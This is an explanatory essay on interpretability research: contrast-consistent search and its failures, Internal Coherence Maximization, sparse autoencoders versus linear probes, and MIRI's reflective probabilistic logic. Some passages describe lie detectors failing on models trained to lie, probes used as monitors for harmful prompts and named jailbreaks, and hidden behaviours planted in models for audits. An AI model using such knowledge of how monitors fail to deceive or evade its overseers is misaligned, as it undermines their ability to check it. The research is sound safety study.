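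In their first experiment, they split film reviews at random into two halves and added a meaningless word to the end of every text, "Banana" in one half and "Shed" in the other. The main model was Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and they trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. The methods classified the original reviews well, but the added words reduced the accuracy of CCS, PCA and another clustering method to about 50%. PCA and the clustering method sorted the texts by "Banana" and "Shed" instead. The CCS results depended on the starting point, and a substantial number of its probes identified the added word 100% of the time.

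Burns and colleagues kept only the lowest-loss run out of ten, while the DeepMind group reported all 50 of its runs. Selecting by loss would help CCS find truth only if truth probes had lower losses than "Banana" probes, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

A commenter in the forum discussion of the paper found the result puzzling. Both texts in a pair end in the same planted word, so a probe that detects "Banana" should output 1 for both. That is a flat contradiction, with a consistency loss of 1. How could CCS have learned it? One of the researchers replied that the probe had learned a combination of the planted word and the answer:

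| Planted word | Output for "yes" text | Output for "no" text | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each pair is now consistent, and the final answer still reveals the planted word. Normalisation does not remove the pattern either, because the outputs for "yes" texts average ½, and subtracting that average leaves +½ for "Banana" and −½ for "Shed".

This explanation works only if the model has a separate direction in its activations for the combination. The commenter thought it would be shocking if models did this in general. The researcher had seen it in visualisations that were not in the paper, but called the broader claim speculation. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) cite later evidence that models do represent such combinations.

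Real datasets rarely contain anything as crude as "Banana", so the next experiment introduced a character called Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each text included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment, and this time CCS did so from nearly every starting point. The effect was weaker in a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and became clear only when the text repeated Alice's view several times.

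This resembles the human simulator that worried ARC, but the researchers note a simpler explanation. The probe may only check whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the answer, without representing what Alice believes. A third experiment prevented word matching by leaving Alice's view out of the final question. It described her instead as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla followed Alice's habit, though PCA mostly did not. The instruction-trained T5 model was less susceptible, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models. There is therefore much weaker evidence that CCS detects a simulated character's beliefs than that it detects prominent words.

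Even an ordinary instruction to interpret each question literally, placed at the start of the prompt, made the probes on Chinchilla more accurate on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Researchers have no principled way to decide which wording reveals what a model believes.

### Two verdicts

Five of the six DeepMind authors published their credences alongside the paper. They were more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for implementing alignment strategies, and 70% confident that the same is true of the wider family of methods that use consistency instead of labels. They reasoned that a very capable model will probably simulate many other agents, whose beliefs will be about as consistent as what the model itself "knows". Burns had hoped there would be only a few such sets of beliefs, but the DeepMind group expected a great many, since internet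 text reflects the beliefs of countless political groups, cultures and famous people.

The group had trouble demonstrating this. They built a dataset of statements that went with a political stance and some mistaken beliefs, hoping to show that CCS probes would track the beliefs of people with that stance, but the probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. Most of the group still put 90–95% on their hypothesis, and one member put 75%. Their confidence about the wider family therefore rested more on argument than on data, which is presumably why it was 70% rather than 95%.

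The review for LessWrong's retrospective appeared about a month later and was more favorable. The reviewer, who had spent roughly eight hours on it and did not specialize in probes, gave Burns's companion post a high rating, but not the highest. The reviewer thought the work had brought the idea of discovering knowledge without labels to a much wider audience and had shown that simple experiments could make progress on a problem many people considered hopeless. But the reviewer also thought the results were somewhat overstated and that CCS in its original form no longer looked promising.

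These two verdicts are compatible, because the DeepMind group was forecasting the method's usefulness and the reviewer was judging the paper's contribution. Someone who replied to the review thought the ideas in the companion post were good, but that they had received far more attention than they otherwise would have because people misunderstood the experiments. If so, much of the follow-up work happened because people misunderstood why the method worked.

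### Attempts at repair

Later researchers mostly accepted the criticisms and tried to measure the problem or fix it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built a testbed for the case that matters most, where a model's output is wrong but its activations may hold the right answer. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the question contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In arithmetic, for instance, a model given "Bob" would accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They then trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob".

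Each probe's score is the chance that it gives a random true statement a higher value than a random false one. A probe that reproduced Bob's errors scored 0.53 on average and one with full access to the model's knowledge scored 0.87, a gap of 0.34. The best method, an ordinary probe trained on labeled contrast pairs, closed 75% of that gap, while CCS closed 54%.

CCS should have had an advantage here, because it needs no labels and can also train on hard questions that nobody knows the answer to. When Mallen and colleagues used it that way, it closed only 15% of the gap. The added data probably contained more distracting contrasts, although the experiment did not isolate the cause. With one model, Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the questions alone reduced the figure for CCS from 67% to about zero.

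One advantage of CCS in these tests was that its probes rarely switched to predicting Bob's wrong answers, whereas probes trained with labels sometimes did, particularly in later layers. CCS probes that were accurate on easy questions also tended to stay accurate on Bob's hard ones. Mallen and colleagues suggested building this tendency into a method that uses labels.

Laurito and colleagues tried to repair the normalisation. They first reproduced the failure with random words on Mistral 7B, where CCS scored 53%. They then sorted the pairs into clusters and subtracted averages within each cluster. To form the clusters, they averaged the two texts in each pair, which cancels the difference between true and false and leaves whatever the texts share, such as the word "Banana". In the table above, all the "yes" texts in the "Banana" cluster have the value 1, so subtracting the cluster's average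 of 1 leaves 0 and removes the planted pattern. Accuracy rose to 77% for CCS and 81% for PCA, compared with 94% for a probe with labels. The researchers said that this does not help separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

The software for CCS also improved. In 2023, Roger warned that the original code contained major bugs, and EleutherAI was writing its own version at the time. A CCS library came out in 2025, so researchers were still using the method well after most people had stopped expecting it to solve the original problem.

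In November 2025 Schouten and Bloem rebuilt the method so that it no longer needed training. They noticed that the consistency loss is easy to satisfy in an uninteresting way. If a direction barely varies at all, then both texts in a pair have values near zero, the probe outputs about 0.5 for each, and the two add up to 1. Consistency is meaningful only relative to how much the activations vary, so Schouten and Bloem minimised a ratio:

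λ = Σ(x + y)² / Σ(x² + y²),

where x and y are again the values of the "yes" and "no" texts along a direction. If a pair has the values +1 and −1, the ratio is 0. If both values are 0.01, their sum is tiny, but the ratio is 0.0004 / 0.0002 = 2, the worst possible. Finding the best direction is a standard problem in linear algebra called an eigenproblem. It has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. A closely related version that uses differences in place of ratios performed about equally well. Across nine datasets, both matched CCS where CCS was reliable, and usually landed between its best and worst runs where it was not.

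The solution also ranks every other direction by how well it contrasts the pairs, which helps to explain failures. On a dataset about everyday causes and effects, CCS did little better than chance. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme values along the top-ranked direction and found that it separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. The second-ranked direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. The contrast between true and false answers was therefore present but not the most prominent, as the DeepMind group had argued. Researchers can use the ranking to see that a dataset contains several competing contrasts, but they still have to recognise which one is truth, which was easy here only because people knew the answers.

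Polarity-Aware CCS moves further from the original purpose of learning things that people don't know. It uses matched pairs of harmful and safe statements to measure whether a model's internal separation of the two stays stable when the wording flips between affirmative and negative. The results differed between architectures and between layers in the 16 language models tested. In this form, the method is a diagnostic of how models organise a concept that people already understand.

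CCS failed at the original problem, and no other method, including those that use labels, has solved it reliably yet. Anthropic describes earlier evaluations of lie detectors as discouraging, partly because detectors trained on one type of lie failed on others. *Did You Lie* reports tests on 13 models that researchers had trained to lie, and whose written reasoning gave evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities got much worse when the lying came from training.

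### Internal Coherence Maximization

The most successful descendant of CCS is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that Wen and colleagues published in June 2025. They used it to have a model label its own training examples.

ICM starts with a few random labels. At each step, it gives an example the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any logical contradictions. Early on, it keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels that no single change would improve.

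Most of the score comes from mutual predictability, the sum of log-probabilities given earlier. Suppose there are 100 proposed solutions to mathematics problems, each labelled correct or incorrect. If the labels match real correctness, a capable model given 99 of them might assign the remaining label a probability of 0.9. The score is then 100 × log 0.9, or about −10.5. If the labels are assigned by coin flip, the model can do no better than 0.5, and the score is about −69.3. The algorithm therefore favours the first set, even though it isn't given the correct labels.

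Mutual predictability avoids the flaw that the DeepMind theorem exposed. The CCS loss checks each pair separately, so an arbitrary set of answers passes as long as "yes" and "no" disagree within each pair. Mutual predictability compares answers across questions, and an arbitrary set scores badly because the model can find no pattern in it. Logical consistency plays a smaller part in ICM. It helps to rule out labelling every solution "correct", which would be very predictable but would break the rule that two different answers to the same problem can't both be right.

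A theoretical account from 2026 interprets methods like ICM as compression. The more probable a label is under a model, the fewer bits it takes to record, so the highest-scoring labels are roughly those with the shortest descriptions under that model. This would explain why ICM does well when the model already has the relevant concept from earlier training, and why it cannot teach the model someone's private taste in poems, which no short description in the model's existing concepts would capture.

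The same reasoning suggests that ICM would be vulnerable to "Banana" and "Shed". Labels that follow a visible word are very easy to predict from other examples, and they need not break any logical rule. A widespread human misconception could also be coherent and predictable. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, ICM performed as well as training on the correct labels. That is encouraging, but people had been able to write the correct labels for that benchmark.

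This success counts somewhat against the DeepMind group's 70% forecast. ICM belongs to the family of methods the group had in mind, since it uses coherence in place of labels. The chat assistant trained with it beat its human-supervised counterpart, which is more direct help than most people would have predicted in December 2023, so someone who held the 70% view then should have lowered it by mid-2025, perhaps to about even odds. But there is no public record of a developer using ICM on a model it has released, and the forecast had no deadline and no definition of "directly helpful". The group's underlying worry also remains, because nothing in ICM distinguishes what a model represents as true from what it predicts a knowledgeable person would write.

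ICM supports only part of the original idea behind CCS. Burns and colleagues hypothesized that models contain useful knowledge which people can extract without labels, and that truth has a logical structure distinctive enough to locate that knowledge. ICM is good evidence for the first hypothesis on tasks where people can check the answers. But it relies mostly on what the model can predict, and uses logic only to rule out some bad solutions.

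## What happened to sparse autoencoders?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became a standard tool for studying the internals of language models, but they did worse than simpler methods on most of the practical tasks where researchers compared the two. Like contrast-consistent search (CCS), an SAE extracts information from a model's activations without labels. CCS is meant to find a single property, truth, while an SAE is meant to list all the concepts a model uses. Developers could use such a list to watch for deception or dangerous knowledge without having to know in advance what to look for.

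### One neuron, several jobs

Language models contain units called neurons, each of which produces one activation. The natural way to study a model is to find out what each neuron responds to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of why this is hard. In the image-recognition network Inception v1, one neuron responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. In a small language model that the researchers trained at Anthropic, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who sees that this neuron is active can't tell which of the four the model has detected. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

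The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work because most concepts are absent from most texts, so the combinations seldom interfere with each other. Researchers call the concepts features. In this invented example, two neurons represent three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
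|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Korean | 0 | 1 |
| Cars | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Neuron 1 responds to cats and cars, and neuron 2 responds to Korean and cars, so their activations are easier to interpret together than separately. The pattern for cars is 0.6 on neuron 1 and 0.8 on neuron 2, and activations of 3 and 4 are exactly five times that pattern.

Superposition is not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still had mixed roles. To see why, suppose that four equally common situations, A to D, each call for a different next word, and that the network has one neuron that is either on or off. Training minimises the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right word. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network can give the right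 word a probability of 1 for A and 1/3 for the others, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the probability is 1/2 in every case, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore produces the mixed neuron. No later analysis could separate A from B in this network, because its activations are the same for both.

### How an SAE works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. It has two parts. The encoder calculates how active each feature is. For each one, it takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the features' patterns, each multiplied by its strength:

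x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its pattern scaled to length 1, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, weighted by a number λ that researchers choose. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every text, and no one could read the result.

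Suppose an SAE has learned the three features in the table above, and the model's activations are 3 and 4. With λ = 1 and no constant, here are four ways the SAE could describe them:

| Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Cats 3, Korean 4 | 3, 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Cars 5 | 3, 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Cars 4.5 | 2.7, 3.6 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

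The second and third descriptions both reproduce the activations perfectly, but the one with a single feature has a lower penalty. The last row has the lowest loss because understating how active a feature is reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error.

The example also shows a weakness, because a Korean text about cats could produce the same activations of 3 and 4, and the loss would still favour "cars". The loss rewards short descriptions, which are correct only if the model's own features are sparse. CCS had a similar problem, since a probe could have a very low loss without having found the truth.

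After training, researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and working out what those texts have in common, or they have another language model do this.

### What Anthropic announced

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained the SAEs on 8 billion sets of activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on one with 4,096. Some features responded to Arabic script, for example, and others to DNA sequences. A rater scored how well an explanation fitted each neuron or feature, on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

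The researchers described their most detailed case studies as an existence proof that such features can be found. Most of machine learning has a single number for measuring whether a method is working. They had also looked for one for SAEs but found nothing satisfactory, and the lack of one caused trouble later.

Anthropic announced the paper in more sweeping terms, saying that for the first time it felt the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". This makes SAEs a declared breakthrough by the researchers' own account, which was never quite true of CCS. The news spread well beyond specialists. The popular blog Astral Codex Ten covered it in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, which said the paper "claims to have gazed inside an AI and seen its soul".

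Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) scaled SAEs up to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any given word or piece of a word. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to images, though the researchers had trained the SAEs only on text.

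One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers set it to ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. This was better evidence than a list of texts that activate the feature, because it showed that changing the feature changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. Other features responded to security flaws in code, biological weapons, flattery, deception and power-seeking. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into these, since a model may have a feature for deception without deceiving anyone.

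Their figures also showed signs of trouble. The SAEs left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million words and word pieces, which left roughly 12 million working features. The researchers had picked the examples they examined most closely because those were easy to interpret. They could show that the bridge feature was strongly active almost only when the text was about the bridge. A monitor for dangerous behaviour also needs features that become active every time their concept appears, which the researchers found harder to measure.

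Other companies followed quickly. OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for its open models. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, had recorded predictions about what the May 2024 paper would achieve.

### A claim that the problem was solved

In November 2023, between Anthropic's two papers, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a much stronger claim in an open letter to President Biden about AI regulation. The letter said that advocates of safety rules often mention the "black box" nature of AI, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Its signatories included Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. The firm later repeated the claim to the UK Parliament.

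Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. *Lies and deception*, a 2024 article about a16z's campaign against a California AI bill, also quotes him calling it "massively against the scientific consensus". Martin Casado, a partner at a16z who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, conceded under pressure that it wasn't true. Carmack called it "clearly incorrect" and admitted he hadn't proofread the letter. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts these admissions and adds that nobody involved is known to have asked either government to correct the record.

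The statement doesn't name any method. Anthropic's first SAE paper had appeared a month before the letter, so a16z could plausibly have meant SAEs by "recent advancements", but nobody has shown that it did. Anthropic had made no such claim. Its paper was about a model with 512 neurons, and even in its announcement Anthropic said that a major obstacle remained.

### Tests against simpler methods

By 2025 many researchers had spent years on SAEs without knowing how well they worked. In March of that year, Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an attempt to test this. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make it possible to do something that was hard without them. They therefore looked for a task that mattered to people outside the field and already had a good method to compare SAEs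 against.

They chose to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. Some of the prompts included a jailbreak, a text meant to get round a model's refusals. Others contained alarming words but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The team trained its probes on one set of prompts and then tested them on prompts with different sources, jailbreaks and disguises:

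| | Training data | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | A standard set of harmful requests and a standard set of harmless ones | A different set of harmful requests, prompts that only look toxic, and ordinary chats |
| Jailbreaks | Two role-plays, a prompt called AIM, and a computer-generated string of characters | "Evil confidant" and a prompt by the jailbreaker known as Pliny |
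| Innocent requests about alarming text | Count the words; ignore one item in a list of instructions | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |

There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 in the out-of-distribution test. The model was Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models.

The researchers compared a probe restricted to a few SAE features with a baseline they called a dense probe, an ordinary linear probe on all the activations. They expected the dense probe to do better on familiar data because it could use everything, and the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar data because having only a handful of meaningful features would make it less able to rely on accidental patterns in the training set.

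The SAE probes instead generalized worse than the dense probe. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. This score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. SAE probes with about 20 features did nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

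In another experiment, the team trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, which contained everything the SAE had kept. This lowered the probes' score by at most 0.003 on familiar data, but on the out-of-distribution test it lowered the score by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with a retrained one. So the SAEs had discarded some information about harmful intent, and the loss became noticeable only on unfamiliar prompts, where a safety monitor matters most.

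Smith and colleagues weren't sure why the SAE probes did worse. The SAEs might have failed to learn the right concepts, or "harmful intent" might be too vague, and too dependent on who labels the data, to be a simple combination of a few concepts. They noted that the second explanation fits poorly with how well the dense probe worked on new data.

The team said that one experiment on one task would not have been enough to change their plans, but others were getting similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) had compared SAE probes with standard methods on more than a hundred datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, the SAE probes rarely did better, and mainly when many labels were wrong or possibly when there was little data. Other groups had reported disappointing results from using SAEs to remove information from models or steer their behaviour, and Apollo Research, an AI safety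 organisation, found that linear probes were better than SAE probes at detecting deception. However, an Anthropic team found that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology. Its SAE probes could pick up evidence from anywhere in a prompt, although Smith and colleagues suspected that a better conventional probe would match them.

The DeepMind team lowered the priority of basic SAE research. They still considered SAEs useful for some purposes, but no longer expected them to transform interpretability, and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. They argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should be easier to find cases where SAEs beat the baselines. That argument is stronger than any single negative result because it doesn't depend on whether harmful intent was a fair test. The decision is also informative because the team had built one of the main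 public sets of SAEs, so it had the skill to make them work and good reason to want them to.

### Do SAEs find the right features?

Probing tests can show that an SAE is not useful for a task, but not whether its features are the ones the model uses, since nobody has a list of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by creating the features themselves. They generated 3,200 random features in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 at a time to make artificial activations. They then trained four modern kinds of SAE on these activations, using the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model.

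In the more realistic version of the test, some features were common and others very rare. All four SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variance, slightly more than the minimum Templeton and colleagues had reported for Claude. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, called TopK, recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The type of SAE also matters a great deal. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none. In the more realistic version, nearly all the features the SAEs found were common ones. If the same holds for real models, SAEs would tend to miss rare concepts, which may include some of those that matter most for safety.

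The artificial data followed the superposition hypothesis exactly, with independent features in random directions. Real models probably have more structure, which could make the task easier or harder.

For real models, the researchers built SAEs that could learn only part of what an SAE normally learns. In one version they set the features' patterns at random and never changed them. In another they did the same to the encoder's weights, which determine what activates each feature. In a third, called soft-frozen, the patterns could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These handicapped SAEs nearly matched the normal ones on the field's usual tests:

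| Test | Partly random SAEs | Normal SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This resembles Roger's finding that random probes did surprisingly well on the tasks used to evaluate CCS. In both cases, researchers had treated a score as impressive without knowing how well a near-random baseline would do.

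The comparison is a little unfair to SAEs, because the soft-frozen ones could still learn a lot. A soft-frozen pattern has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the pattern can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting point. Two random patterns in the main model tested, which has 2,304 dimensions, would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The results are stronger evidence against the usual tests than evidence that normal SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude much the same.

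### What SAEs are still good for

SAEs did prove useful in one part of the DeepMind experiment. Early on, the researchers looked at which features best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation and appeared to detect harm. The team removed this and similar differences, and doubted that it would have noticed them with linear probes alone.

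This correction helped the dense probe as well, so the final comparison understates how useful the SAEs were. But Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws more simply, by running a linear probe over a large body of ordinary text and looking at what activated it most.

In the debugging task, nobody knew to look for question marks. Detecting harm was different because people knew which concept they wanted and had thousands of labelled examples, and it is hard for a method without labels to compete under those conditions. A 2026 position paper uses this difference to defend SAEs, arguing that they are suited to discovering unknown concepts and that the negative results mostly concern known ones. Smith and colleagues had already seen promise in similar uses, including auditing models for hidden problems, investigating puzzling behaviour and suggesting hypotheses about large collections of text.

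The defence is reasonable and fits the pattern of results well, but accepting it means giving up the hope people had in 2023 and 2024 that SAEs would provide a list of a model's parts complete enough to monitor and steer it. An incomplete tool can still be valuable for suggesting things to investigate, but someone has to check each suggestion by other means.

Research on SAEs continued, as Arb's 2025 survey showed, and in December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related tools for its newer open models. By the levels of follow-through set out earlier, SAEs did very well on replication, extension and use by others. They were weakest at the top level, making a deployed model safer, because researchers who trained SAEs on deployed models did so to study them.

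Anthropic's priorities have changed too. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the company's interpretability team had historically focused on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had moved substantially towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as catching bad behaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning. Lindsey's reasons include the growing number of real incidents to investigate. The team no longer treats solving the engineering problem it announced in 2023 as its main job, though the update doesn't amount to a verdict against SAEs.

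### Back to neurons

The case for SAEs began with the observation that individual neurons are unreadable. In 2026, several groups challenged it.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons and SAE features as building blocks for circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour. The test was a simple grammatical task in which a model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". The researchers estimated how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributed to this preference, kept the 200 or so that mattered most, and set the others to their average values. The model's preferences were almost unchanged, and SAE features did no better.

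Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used an unnecessarily weak baseline. A layer of the model first calculates its neurons' activations and then mixes them to produce an output. Previous studies had used the mixed output as the baseline. Arora and colleagues used the activations before mixing and got circuits about a hundred times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs. The weak baseline does not explain the 2023 result, because Bricken and colleagues had measured the neurons before mixing and still found them uninterpretable. However, their model was tiny, and larger models may be organised differently.

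In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went much further. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the standard view. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit in Inception v1 that introduced researchers to superposition. A car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and the two assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network does so, and knows of no second published example. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% are in a network of the same size, trained on the same data, with ordinary improvements to the architecture.

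Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean units. The estimate also depends on the threshold below which researchers ignore an activation. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the figures preliminary.

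On this account, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things began with a single role that gradually expanded. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might not realize these were connected.

A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer numbers for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to tell text that activated a given neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

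inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether the first of these results holds for other models. The study covered 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed to keep its loss within the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which seems to support Goodfire. But larger models have far more neurons, so the number needed for each word or piece of a word rose about twentyfold. Someone trying to follow what a large model is doing still has a great many neurons to read, even if each one is clear.

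Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme suggested another reason why neurons had seemed so confusing. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) points out that most earlier work described neurons by what activates them, and looks instead at what each neuron adds to the model's output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

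These findings weaken the original argument for SAEs, but they don't settle whether superposition occurs. A network could represent more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons, even if each neuron has a sensible role. Shone and Dunlap found something like this for facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts. Interpretable neurons also wouldn't replace every SAE, because some SAEs are used on parts of a model that have no neurons. Templeton and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on the running total to which each of Claude's layers adds its output.

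SAEs face a higher burden of proof than in 2023, when an SAE was worth training if it was more readable than the model's neurons, which nobody could read. An SAE now has to reveal something that the neurons don't, because the neurons are already part of the model and need no extra training. The evidence in favor of neurons is only weeks or months old, though, and much of it relies on automated descriptions, which also made partly random SAEs look good.

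Neurons have not yet passed the practical test that SAEs failed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried them on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. They also detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

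## What became of the theorems about reasoning agents?

The theorems proved mathematically sound and led to more mathematics, but there is no public record of anyone using them in a deployed AI system. They came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, and from the mathematicians and programmers who attended its workshops. Contrast-consistent search and sparse autoencoders are tools for examining existing models, but MIRI wanted to work out in advance how a very capable system should reason about mathematics, itself and other systems. Researchers now call this field agent foundations.

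### A language that describes its own probabilities

Suppose an AI plans to replace itself with an improved version and tries to prove that it can trust the new version's conclusions. A sufficiently strong, consistent mathematical system can't prove that everything it proves is true, and can only prove this about weaker systems. If every version had to prove its successor trustworthy, each would have to use weaker mathematics than the one before. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) calls this the "Löb Problem", after the logician Martin Löb.

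Alfred Tarski had found a related obstacle in the 1930s. An expressive language can't contain a word that correctly identifies the language's true sentences, because someone could then write "This sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it wasn't.

Paul Christiano, later one of the authors of ARC's report on latent knowledge, suggested replacing truth with probability. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed the idea at a MIRI workshop and wrote it up as "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". They consider a reasoner that gives every sentence φ a probability P(φ). Its probabilities have to be coherent, and The n-Category Café (2016), a mathematics blog, lists what that requires. Logical truths have probability 1, equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and

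P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

The reasoner's language also has a symbol for its own probabilities. Let P('φ') be the expression inside the language that refers to the probability of φ. The theorem says that for any consistent set of axioms, there is a coherent P that is certain of the axioms and obeys this reflection principle for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

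In words, whenever the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the reasoner is certain that it does.

Yudkowsky's example is a sentence G that reads "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the reasoner gave G a probability of 20%, it would be certain that the probability was below 30% and therefore that G was true, so the probability would have to be 100%. If it gave G 40%, it would be certain that G was false, so the probability would have to be 0%. The only value left is exactly 30%. The reasoner is then certain that the probability is between 29.99% and 30.01%, but not whether it is below 30%. It gives a 30% chance to the probability being slightly below 30%, which is the condition for G to be true, so giving G a probability of 30% is consistent.

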